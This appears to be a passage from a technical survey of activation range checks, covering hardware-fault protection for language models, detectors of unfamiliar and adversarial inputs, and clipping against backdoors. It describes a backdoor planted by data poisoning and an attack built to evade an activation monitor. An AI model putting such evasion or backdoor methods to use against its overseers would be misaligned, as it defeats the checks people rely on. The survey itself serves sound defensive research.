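Without the doubling, the bounds raised the SDC rate above that of the unprotected model in tests of Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A single prompt doesn't produce the full range of normal values, so the bounds clipped normal activations of later tokens. Widening the bounds by a factor of 1.25 cut the SDC rate sharply, and factors up to 2.5 worked about as well. Sun and colleagues chose 2 because multiplying by 2 is quick. Wider bounds let somewhat larger errors through, but this matters little for the worst bit flips,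 which multiply a float16 value by 65,536.

FT2 clamps out-of-range values to the bound instead of zeroing them because they may be genuine. For example, if the largest value during the first token is 1,500, the doubled bound is 3,000. If a later token produces a normal activation of 3,200, clamping changes it by 200 instead of the 3,200 that zeroing would. Geissler and colleagues found clamping clearly worse than zeroing against weight faults in image networks, so Sun and colleagues go too far in saying that the choice hardly matters in those networks, where bounds are close to zero.

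Per-request bounds also limit what FT2 can detect. An unusual prompt helps set its own bounds, so FT2 treats most of its large activations as normal. This helps fault protection by avoiding the damage that mismatched datasets cause, but it would be a serious weakness in a monitor meant to flag unusual prompts.

### What FT2 achieved

Sun and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, XTREME (another question-answering set) and GSM8K. In each run, they flipped one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit in the outputs of linear layers. Across the whole study, they injected over 11 million faults and used about 8,000 GPU hours.

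They counted a run as SDC only if the answer became wrong. For example, a model correctly said that the Australian state of Victoria has about 63,519 full-time teachers. If a fault changed the answer to 1,548, the number of public schools, the run counted as SDC, but not if the fault changed only the wording.

FT2 cut the SDC rate by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time, with a worst case of 8.91%. The comparison included Ranger and two methods for vision transformers, MaxiMals and Global Clipper.

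| Method | Critical layers protected | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | none | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | value, attention output | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | attention output, last MLP layer | 0.81% |
| FT2 | all | 0.25% |
| FT2 with offline bounds | all | 0.204% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for first-token bounds, because they use the same layers and differ only in where the bounds come from. Offline profiling takes many hours of GPU time and gains less than 0.05 percentage points.

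When exponent bits were flipped in Llama2-7B running GSM8K, Ranger lowered the SDC rate by only 0.28% and MaxiMals by 1.71% (apparently percentage points). Global Clipper lowered it to 1.25% and FT2 to 0.19%. MaxiMals did worse here than its average suggests because it doesn't protect the up layer, which OPT and GPT-J lack.

Sun and colleagues had to rebuild MaxiMals and Global Clipper without the original code, so the comparison may understate how well those methods work. They also used only 50 questions per dataset, all of which the models answered correctly when no faults were present.

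### The unprotected first token

FT2 has no bounds until the first token is finished. Sun and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the first token took less than 9% of the running time in their tests. They also injected faults into the first token only, replacing any NaN with 0. The SDC rate was at most 0.41%, compared with 2.62% to 8.56% for faults anywhere in an unprotected run.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the task. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, computation faults during the first token lowered Phi's accuracy from 84.00% to 79.35%, while faults during later tokens had no effect. The first token is the answer here, so FT2 would finish recording its bounds after the model had already answered. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, accuracy was 83.03% without faults, 82.90% with first-token faults and 82.91% with later faults.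 FT2's tests used answers of 60 or 180 tokens, which suit its assumption.

Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and starting again if the two copies differ. This caught 82.20% of the harmful faults in the prompt-processing and first-token stages, and made the first token 3.37% slower. The method needs no bounds, so it could cover the stage that FT2 does not.

### RangeGuard and faults in memory

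FT2 assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory. These codes store a few extra bits with each block of data and use them to detect and repair flipped bits, but they cannot repair every error. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or about once every 18 hours.

GPU memory typically has only 16 spare bits for every 256 bits of data, too few to restore many corrupted bits exactly. RangeGuard uses the spare bits to protect each value's approximate size. One version for 16-bit numbers sorts them into four ranges:

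| Range | Replacement after a fault |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 and above | 8 |

When the GPU writes a block, the memory controller finds the range of each value and stores a code computed from those ranges in the spare bits. When the GPU reads the block, the controller recomputes the ranges and checks them against the code. If a bit flip has turned 0.7 into 2.4 × 10^38, the controller uses the code to determine that the value belongs in the lowest range and replaces it with 0.5. If 0.7 has become 0.6, the range is the same, so the controller leaves the value at 0.6.

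Unlike FT2, RangeGuard compares each value with its own earlier range, so an intact activation of 4,000 passes however unusual it is. But the top range has no upper limit. The four-range version would miss a flip that turns 10 into 1.8 × 10^20, because both numbers are above 8. Large normal activations are therefore a problem for RangeGuard too.

In simulated tests with bursts of flipped bits, unprotected Llama models lost accuracy when about one bit in ten billion was flipped. With RangeGuard, Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its normal accuracy up to one in ten million, and Llama-3.2-1B up to one in a million. The simulated slowdown was 0.008%, but the method requires new circuits in the memory controller. Accuracy fell sharply when the ranges were too narrow or too wide for the model's values. RangeGuard also cannot catch a computation error that occurs before the value reaches memory, because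 the code would be based on the wrong value. FT2 might catch such an error, so the two could be used together.

### Faults that range checks miss

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits at a lower level than Huang and colleagues, in the registers that hold data for individual GPU instructions. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, one fault caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. These rates are much higher than those in the FT2 tests, partly because they include crashes and count any changed token as SDC.

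Chai and colleagues traced 200 cases of SDC to their causes. In 89% of them, the fault had produced a wrong number, often a huge one. In one case, about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10^37. Flips in the top exponent bit caused SDC in up to 24.2% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. These results support the basic idea of range restriction.

The other 11% were address errors, in which the GPU read from or wrote to the wrong place in memory. A correct number in the wrong place can be well within range, so a range check may not detect the error. Chai and colleagues also found that the most fragile component was the final layer, which turns the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens, but the FT2 tests injected no faults there.

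### Checksums

A checksum can catch errors that stay within the normal range. It uses a property of matrix multiplication: if Y = WX, then

(column sums of W) × X = column sums of Y

Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let X be the column (5, 6). Then Y = WX is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The column sums of W are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault changes 39 to 40, Y adds up to 57 and the two totals no longer match. A range check would almost certainly miss such a small error. The checksum also needs no reference data, and an unusual prompt can't cause a false alarm.

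The main drawback of a classical checksum system is the extra computation. It recomputes the product after every error, even though language models tolerate most small ones. ReaLM, a method by Xie and colleagues, ignores errors below a size threshold, counts the rest, and recomputes only if there are too many. Xie and colleagues set these thresholds by injecting errors and measuring how much the model could tolerate, so ReaLM needs examples of faults even though the checksum doesn't.

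ReaLM is meant for chips that run at low voltage, which saves energy but causes more arithmetic errors. In one test, errors in the key layers of a small OPT model raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 18.54. ReaLM reduced the rise to 0.29. It added 1.42% to circuit area and 1.79% to power use. Energy savings over earlier methods reached 35.83% for one layer type that tolerates errors well, but were only 2% to 3% for the attention output and last MLP layers, where ReaLM can ignore few errors.

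Checksums and range checks are alternative ways to protect the linear layers. The published overheads don't show which is better, because ReaLM's are for added circuits and FT2's are for software. Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead of checksums by applying them only to layers that preserve or shrink the vector's length, which account for about 31% of the matrix work, and recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults.

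Checksums and range checks can also complement each other. The checksum identity holds for matrix multiplication but not for most other steps, and it can't reveal a weight that was already corrupt when the chip computed the column sums. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods in the attention computation, using checksums for the matrix products and a range check for the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The softmax divides by a sum of n terms, one for each token, and no term can exceed 1, so a sum above n must be an error. Setting this bound requires no reference data because it follows from the arithmetic. Together, the checks increased attention's running time by 13.9% on average.

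Checksums cannot detect misbehaviour, because the arithmetic is correct even when a model gives a deceptive answer or processes a strange prompt. A range check responds to unusual values whatever their cause, so it could in principle detect more than hardware faults.

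## Activation envelopes as detectors of unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten labels to every picture, even a picture of something else. Such a picture is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. In both cases the hardware computes every activation correctly, so a range check can detect either kind of input only if it pushes activations outside their usual range.

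The range checks used to detect unfamiliar and adversarial inputs mostly have different origins from Ranger. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) adapted them from program analysis, where software tools compute an interval for each variable in a program. *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2021) adapted them from software testing. Both methods record the minimum and maximum of each neuron, much as the hardware engineers did.

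### One box per cluster

A layer near the network's output responds differently to different classes, so a single box around all normal activations would be very loose. Henzinger and colleagues store several smaller boxes for each class instead.

1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the activations at the chosen layer, keeping only the images that the network classifies correctly.
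2. Within each class, group the recorded vectors using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep adding clusters until another one barely improves the fit.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These form the cluster's box.

When a new image arrives, the monitor looks up the boxes for the class the network predicted. If the activation vector is inside any of them, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it warns that the image may show something new.

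The paper illustrates this with a layer of two neurons. For one class, the training activations fill the box from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. The other class's box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. A new vector of (0.35, 0.30) is outside both boxes, although a single box around all the training points would contain it. The monitor also warns if a vector is inside the box of one class but the network has predicted the other, as when the vector is (0.02, 0.33), which is in the second class's box, and the prediction is the first class.

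By construction, the monitor never rejects a correctly classified training image. If the reference data are so complete that no further image of a known class would enlarge any box, every warning is genuine. The monitor can still miss a new kind of object, because the object's activations can fall inside an existing box.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and then running them on all the classes. The datasets contained images of handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. They mainly compared the monitor with a confidence threshold, which rejects an image if the network gives its chosen class a probability below 0.9 or 0.99. The threshold did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, because the network tended to put nearly all the probability on one class even for objects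 that weren't in its training data.

The boxes gave false warnings largely because reference data was missing. When the researchers added the known classes' test images to the boxes, these warnings disappeared, and the detection of new classes often barely changed. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%, the same margin Li and colleagues used for their hardware fault detector. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false warnings.

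Other shapes did not work as well as boxes. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons have different ranges. Octagons capture some of the correlations that boxes ignore, because they also limit combinations of each pair of neurons. But boxes on four layers caught more new digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers somewhat favour boxes in this comparison.

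The confidence threshold is a special case of a box. At the output layer, it bounds the predicted class's probability between the threshold and 1 and leaves the other classes' probabilities unbounded. A hardware range check and the most common test of a classifier's confidence therefore have the same mathematical form.

### Measuring the empty space in a box

A box can be mostly empty if its data points lie near opposite corners, and any input that lands in the empty part passes the check. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much of this empty space they remove by clustering the data. They divide the single box around all the data into equal cells, then count the cells that the smaller boxes around the clusters touch.

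In their example, three points lie towards the upper left, at (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and two towards the lower right, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). With five intervals on each axis, the box around all five points has 25 cells. Clustering puts the three upper points in one box, which touches four cells, and the two lower points in another, which touches three. Together the two boxes cover 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%, which leaves much less space where an unfamiliar input would go undetected. Smaller clusters reduce the coverage further, but a cluster with a single point produces a box that accepts almost no new inputs.

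Wu and colleagues also build a second set of boxes from images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts a prediction if the activations fall only in a box of correct cases, returns "uncertain" if they fall in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. If it often returns "uncertain", either the boxes are too coarse or the network doesn't separate its correct answers from its mistakes.

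The experiment tested 480 monitors on a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings. The test set had 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing, which was absent from the network's training data. The monitors raised few false alarms but often missed the clothing, and smaller clusters reduced the misses. The best clustering setting differed between classes. The output layer worked best for a network trained on digits, while an earlier layer was usually better for one trained on clothing.

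This makes the method harder to use than one would expect from the simple recipe. An engineer can measure cell coverage and uncertain verdicts without any unfamiliar images, and use them to narrow down the clustering settings. But choosing the setting with the best detection rate requires examples of what the monitor is supposed to catch.

### Clipping before scoring

Like Ranger, *ReAct* clips activations in image classifiers, but it does so because classifiers are often very confident about OOD images. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. On normal images, the average activation was nearly the same for every neuron. On OOD images, it varied widely between neurons, and some had sharp positive peaks. Those peaks feed directly into the class scores, so they can make the network unjustifiably confident.

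The method replaces each activation hᵢ in this layer with min(hᵢ, c), where c is the 90th percentile of activations on normal data. The network then computes its class scores f₁ to f_K from the clipped values, and the detector combines them into one number, usually the energy score:

S = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

A low S means that no class has a high score, and the detector flags the image as unfamiliar.

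A toy example with one class shows why clipping helps. Suppose the class score is the sum of four activations, and c is 1.

| Image | Activations | Score before clipping | Score after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliar | (3.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Before clipping, the unfamiliar image has the higher score because of one large activation. Afterwards, the two are easy to tell apart.

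Ranger clamps activations to repair faulty values, and it sets its bound at the recorded maximum so that normal values pass unchanged. ReAct has no correct value to recover, since the large activations it clips are the network's true response to the image. Its bound is low enough to clip a tenth of normal activations, but the method works because clipping removes more from unfamiliar images than from normal ones.

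Sun, Guo and Li support this with a simple model. Suppose an activation follows a bell curve with mean 0.5, except that negative values are set to 0 and values above 1 are clipped to 1. Their formula shows that clipping at 1 lowers the average activation by about 0.04 when the curve's standard deviation is 0.5, and by about 0.20 when it is 1. A long tail of high values, which they observed on all four of their OOD datasets, makes the reduction larger still.

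They tested ResNet-50 on photographs of plants and animals, scenes and textures from outside the ImageNet classes. The table gives the miss rate, meaning the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of normal ones. (The papers call this the false positive rate, or FPR95, because they count a normal image as the positive case.)

| Clipping level | Bound c | Miss rate | Accuracy on normal images |
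|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99th percentile | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95th percentile | 1.50 | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80th percentile | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65th percentile | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

Lowering the bounds helps until it starts removing the differences between normal images. The loss of accuracy at the 90th percentile is avoidable, because once an image passes the check, the network can classify it using the unclipped activations. Ranger can't do this, because the car uses the answer computed from the clipped values.

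ReAct needs no real OOD images, but Sun, Guo and Li needed artificial ones to choose the percentile. They tried seven percentiles on images of random noise and kept the best. The benefit varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clipping lowered the energy score's miss rate only from 35.60% to 32.91%.

The peaks may arise partly because batch normalisation uses averages from the training data, which don't fit unfamiliar images. When the researchers recomputed these averages from a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared and AUROC rose to between 0.91 and 0.996, depending on the dataset. A deployed system couldn't do this because it would have to identify the unfamiliar images first. Networks with other kinds of normalisation have similar peaks, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

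### Separate bounds for each channel

ReAct uses one upper bound for the whole layer. Later methods set a lower and an upper bound for each channel (each of the layer's separate outputs), much as FitAct did for hardware faults. BATS sets them at the channel's mean plus or minus a fixed number of standard deviations, and LAPS lets that number vary between channels. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) refines these bounds further.

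TSRE bases the width of each channel's range partly on how well the channel separates the known classes and how active it is. It then corrects for lopsided distributions. If μ is a channel's mean, σ its standard deviation, λ the width and S its skewness (a measure of lopsidedness), the bounds are

lower = μ − λσ − S, upper = μ + λσ − S

With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2, λ = 2 and S = 0.1, the range is 0 to 0.8 instead of 0.1 to 0.9. A channel with a long tail of high values has positive skewness, so its range moves down towards most of its values. The network clips each activation to its range, and the detector computes the energy score as before. The correction is a little crude because skewness has no units, but TSRE subtracts it directly from bounds that do. The size of the shift relative to the range therefore depends on the channel's scale.

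Gao and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet networks, using the same four kinds of OOD images as Sun, Guo and Li.

| Method | Miss rate, MobileNet-V2 | Miss rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no clipping | 62.39% | 58.41% |
| ReAct | 50.18% | 32.68% |
| BATS | 53.11% | 30.16% |
| LAPS | 34.99% | 23.68% |
| TSRE | 27.60% | 20.85% |

Letting the width vary by channel made the largest difference after ReAct. Going from LAPS to TSRE gained 7.39 percentage points on MobileNet-V2, and removing the skewness correction lost 4.75 of those points. The gain on ResNet-50 was only 2.83 points and is hard to interpret, because reruns of the same method can differ by more. For example, Sun, Guo and Li reported a miss rate of 45.02% for ReAct on MobileNet-V2, five points lower than in this comparison.

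On ResNet-18, TSRE also missed more texture images than ReAct did (44.91% compared with 40.35%). Even the detector with the best average in the table passes one unfamiliar image in five as normal, at a setting that flags 5% of normal images. These detectors are useful filters, but a safety case couldn't rely on one alone.

### Adversarial inputs and attackers who know the monitor

Unlike OOD images, adversarial inputs may be designed to get past the monitor. Most of the attacks in these tests use the network's gradient, which gives the direction of pixel changes that increases the error fastest. FGSM takes one step in that direction, PGD and BIM take many small steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but can change it a lot.

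Rossolini and colleagues count how many neurons are out of range. They take each class's bounds from training images that the network classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9. For a new image, the monitor counts the neurons outside the bounds of the predicted class. If that number is η and the class's threshold is τ, the confidence is

confidence = 2^(−η/τ)

The confidence falls below one half when η, the number of out-of-range neurons, exceeds τ, and the monitor then rejects the prediction. In one example with τ = 10, a normal image of an 8 had two neurons out of range, giving a confidence of 0.87. The network classified an image altered with FGSM as a 6, but 63 neurons were outside the range for a 6, giving a confidence of 0.013. Counting neurons is less strict than using a box, which would reject both images.

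The bounds come from normal images alone, but the thresholds don't. Rossolini and colleagues set each τ using both normal and adversarial images. They tested small networks on digits and clothing:

| Input | Correct verdicts, digits | Correct verdicts, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, small change | 99.8% | 85.5% |
| PGD, small change | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| BIM, small change | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| CW | 97.1% | 81.3% |
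| Patch | 100% | 100% |
| Normal images | 99.1% | 89.0% |

These attacks took no account of the monitor. The researchers then designed one that did, on the assumption that the attacker knew every bound. It tries to change the label while minimising the total overshoot:

penalty = sum over all neurons of max(0, v − v_max) + max(0, v_min − v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, and v_min and v_max are its bounds. Detection fell to 74.9% on digits and 87.4% on clothing at the attack's most effective setting. The researchers added some of these new attacks to the calibration data and reset the thresholds, which raised detection to 92.5% and 93.1%. Verdicts on normal images hardly changed. These results are encouraging, but the second test used the same attack as the first, so it is weak evidence of how well detection would hold up against an attacker who adapts again.

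The digit results may also overstate how well the method works. The images have plain black backgrounds, on which even slight noise is unusual, and an attacker has more places to hide changes in a photograph. The drop on clothing images is consistent with this. Detection was very poor without the monitor on the first layer, whereas ReAct works best on the second-to-last layer. Unfamiliar objects seem to stand out in late layers, where activations reflect the content of the image, while pixel noise seems to stand out in early layers.

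In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) fit their detector without adversarial examples and replace fixed bounds with a statistical test at each layer. The test finds the reference images whose activations are most similar to the new image's and checks whether their classes are as expected.

Suppose that for images classified as cats, 90% of such neighbours are usually cats and 10% are dogs. A new image classified as a cat has three cats and seven dogs among its ten nearest neighbours. The test statistic compares the observed counts kᵢ with the expected ones eᵢ:

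T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / eᵢ) = 3 log(3/9) + 7 log(7/1) ≈ 10.3

With nine cats and one dog, T would be 0. The detector converts T to a p-value, the share of normal images with a statistic at least as large, and combines the p-values of all the layers. Converting to p-values also gives range checks on several layers a way to compare overshoots in different layers.

An adversarial image should look unusual for the class the network predicts and fairly normal for the class it really shows. The final score is therefore the log of the highest combined p-value for any other class divided by the combined p-value for the predicted class. If these p-values are 0.4 and 0.001, the score is log(0.4 / 0.001), or about 6.0. An ordinary image might have p-values of 0.002 and 0.5, giving a score of about −5.5.

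Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against PGD, CW and FGSM attacks on networks for digits, house numbers and small photographs. They also designed an attack that pulls an image's activations towards neighbours of the wrong class. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the whole network but only part of the detector, and may not know its threshold or which layers it uses. Their detector beat five others in almost every comparison, though one of the five had higher precision, averaged across thresholds, against the new attack on house numbers.

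On out-of-distribution images, the method beat the two other detectors that used only normal data. It did worse than a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar images, even though those examples came from different classes than the test images. Labelled anomalies can therefore help a detector find other kinds of anomalies, at least when the kinds are broadly similar.

### Peak shifts and bulk shifts

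The closest link between hardware faults and abnormal inputs is a 2023 monitor by Geissler and colleagues that checks for both. They use "peak shift" for the few large jumps typical of memory faults and "bulk shift" for the many small changes caused by noise or blur. Quantiles can capture both patterns. For example, if a layer's channels produce the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a peak shift might change only the 5 to 5,000. A bulk shift might raise every value by 0.5, which moves the median as well as the maximum.

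The monitor works in five steps.

1. Add up each feature map, so that every channel in a layer gives one number.
2. Sort the numbers for the layer and take eleven quantiles, from the smallest value through the 10th, 20th and later percentiles to the largest.
3. Record the minimum and maximum of each quantile on fault-free images. Geissler and colleagues used a random 20% of the training data, following Ranger.
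4. For a new image, convert each quantile q into a marker between 0 and 1, using the recorded bounds.
5. Pass the markers to a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about individual markers.

For a quantile above its minimum, the marker is

marker = ½ × (1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|))

A similar formula measures how far q has fallen below its minimum. If a quantile normally stays between 10 and 50, a value of 40 gives a marker of 0.40, a value of 60 gives 0.60 and a value of 5,000 gives 1. A plain range check would only test whether the marker is above 0.5. The tree can split at any cut-off and combine several markers, so it can also use shifts within the recorded bounds.

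Geissler and colleagues tested three object detectors (YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet), each trained on two datasets, and two classifiers (ResNet-50 and AlexNet). They degraded the input images with noise, blur or reduced contrast at three strengths, and flipped single bits in stored weights and activations. Only about 1% to 3% of random flips changed the output, so they also tested flips in the top three exponent bits. The monitor was meant to detect silent data corruption, which in an object detector meant an extra missed object or false detection.

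| Network | Markers / layers | Precision | Recall | Reduced markers / layers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, street scenes | 825 / 75 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 3 / 2 | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| RetinaNet, everyday objects | 781 / 71 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 2 / 2 | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 583 / 53 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 3 / 3 | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| AlexNet | 55 / 5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 4 / 3 | 95.0% | 98.8% |

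The researchers produced the reduced versions by ranking the markers by their importance to the tree, then retraining it with the fewest that kept at least 95% of the original precision and recall. In a further search, they found that two markers from two layers were enough for every network except AlexNet. In most cases, these small monitors reached precision of up to about 96% and recall of up to about 98%.

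One of the two markers usually has to be in the last few layers, because a monitor in an earlier layer can't detect a fault that happens after it. The other belongs in the first half of the network, where it detects degraded images and helps distinguish them from memory faults. The tree can also identify the type of fault, although some of its noise alarms were false. In the worst case, ResNet-50, only 75.8% of noise alarms were correct.

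With so few markers, monitoring increased the object detectors' running time by 0.3% to 1.6%. The increase was 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, which do less computation than the detectors.

The precision figures come from data with about two faulty cases for every fault-free one. At that ratio, 96% precision and 98% recall mean that roughly 8% of fault-free images trigger false alarms, so precision would be far lower where faults are rare. The markers may separate the cases well enough for a stricter threshold to help, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

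Geissler and colleagues didn't test adversarial inputs. The FGSM image with 63 neurons out of range looks more like a bulk shift than a peak shift, so quantile markers might catch some attacks. But summing each feature map discards the positions of its activations, and an attacker could try to keep the sum the same by raising some values and lowering others.

This monitor is partly a probe because its decision rule comes from labelled faults. Geissler and colleagues also tried a linear classifier on the same markers, which is close to the linear probes interpretability researchers use. On YOLO with street scenes, the linear classifier identified the type of fault with 86.0% precision and 95.7% recall, compared with 97.3% and 99.1% for the tree. Adding three hidden layers raised its precision to 91.7%, still below the tree's.

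### Open-set scores for hardware faults

Researchers have also done the reverse, using methods for unfamiliar inputs to detect hardware faults. Open-set recognition studies classifiers that can reject objects from unknown classes. Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, applied its scores to bit flips in a small image classifier, treating a faulty run as an outlier among normal outputs. They focused on the largest class score before the softmax and compared it with other scores, including the energy score. The largest class score detected faults satisfactorily, with almost no extra computation and no retraining.

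However, a threshold that detects unfamiliar images may not detect faults. An unfamiliar image typically lowers the largest class score, but a flipped exponent bit can make it enormous. A detector that flags only low scores would miss this fault, because a high score normally indicates confidence. Catching it also requires an upper bound, which makes the detector a range check on the output.

Clipping can also hide hardware faults. If a bit flip turns an activation in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer into 10^38, ReAct cuts it to 1.00 before computing the energy score. The score may then look normal, and the network may even give the right answer, so the fault can go unnoticed. A system that uses ReAct and also needs to report faults should check the activation's range before clipping it.

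## Activation bounds against backdoors

Clipping activations can also disable a backdoor. In the usual attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to a small fraction of the training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the target class to almost any image that carries the trigger. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 of the 50,000 training images can be enough. Someone who downloads the network can't discover the backdoor by measuring accuracy on ordinary images, and usually has no access to the training data.

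Most tests of activation bounds against backdoors date from before 2025 and used image classifiers or small game-playing agents.

### Why a trigger can cause large activations

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) observed in *MM-BD* that backdoor triggers produce abnormally large activations in some neurons of each layer, and attributed this to overfitting. Photographs of birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so the network learns to weight it heavily. The trigger also has to outweigh all the evidence in the image for the true class.

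For a simple linear classifier, they show how strong the trigger has to be. Call the lead of one class's score over the next highest the margin, and suppose the network classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. Let x be an image of a dog, v the trigger and "truck" the target class. Then

dog(x) − truck(x) ≥ τ

truck(x + v) − dog(x + v) ≥ τ

Because the scores are linear, adding the two lines cancels x:

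truck(v) − dog(v) ≥ 2τ

If clean images have a margin of at least 5, the trigger has to shift the balance by at least 10. A few neurons could supply that total with very large activations, or hundreds could each supply a little. An upper bound on each neuron helps mainly in the first case.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether a network has a backdoor. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the input with the largest possible margin, and flag the network if one class's margin is an outlier. The search needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10, the test caught at least 76.7% of the poisoned networks for each of ten kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the clean ones.

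### Finding the smallest bounds

Once they have detected a backdoor, Wang and colleagues disable it with a method called MM-BM. It replaces each activation h with min(h, z), where z is an upper bound for that neuron, and leaves the network's weights alone. The aim is to find the smallest bounds that preserve accuracy on a few clean images:

minimise Σ ‖z_l‖, subject to accuracy on the clean images ≥ π

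Here z_l is the list of bounds for layer l, ‖z_l‖ is its length as a vector, and π is 95%. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient descent, so in practice the method minimises

L = average of (clipped score − original score)² + λ × Σ ‖z_l‖

The average is over the clean images and all the classes. The first term keeps the network's scores on clean images where they were, and the second pushes the bounds down. The fitting has four steps.

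1. Set every bound far above the normal activations, so that nothing is clipped.
2. Adjust the bounds by gradient descent to reduce L.
3. Check the accuracy on the clean images. If it is at least π, increase λ to push the bounds lower; otherwise, decrease λ.
4. Repeat, and keep the smallest bounds that met the accuracy requirement.

Wang and colleagues used 20 clean images per class to fit one activation bound for each filter in three convolutional layers. Fitting took about 25 seconds. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that work on images from every class except the target.

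| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch of random noise | 99.9% | 1.8% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| 3×3 patch of one colour | 98.4% | 5.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Faint 3×3 patch | 96.9% | 9.9% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| One brightened pixel | 91.3% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91.1% | 90.7% |

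The chessboard trigger brightens every second pixel by 3 on a scale of 255, and clipping had almost no effect on it. To find out why, Wang and colleagues refitted the bounds on images that carried the trigger and were labeled with the target class. These bounds show how large the activations must be for the trigger to work. Some filters needed much higher bounds for the noise patch than for clean images, but the two sets of bounds were nearly the same for the chessboard. In the terms Geissler and colleagues use for hardware faults and noisy images, the patch causes a peak shift and the chessboard causes something closer to a bulk shift.

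Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) got weaker results with the same clipping method in *PAD-FT*, even against patches. On CIFAR-10 networks, 20% to 29% of attacks still succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned, and 10% to 13% succeeded when 5% were poisoned. The attacks in the table above used between 500 and 2,000 poisoned images, or roughly 1% to 4%, so heavier poisoning may make a backdoor harder to clip away. The number of classes seems to matter too, since fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

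### Tight bounds and loose bounds

MM-BM and Ranger both cap activations that are too large, but they choose the cap differently. Suppose a neuron's activations on clean images are mostly below 1.2, with a single value of 3.0, and a backdoor trigger raises the neuron's activation to 2.8. Ranger would set the bound at 3.0, the largest value seen on clean images, so the trigger's activation would pass unchanged. MM-BM would try lower bounds. If the network still classifies the clean images correctly with a bound of 1.5, MM-BM would adopt that bound and cut the trigger's activation from 2.8 to 1.5.

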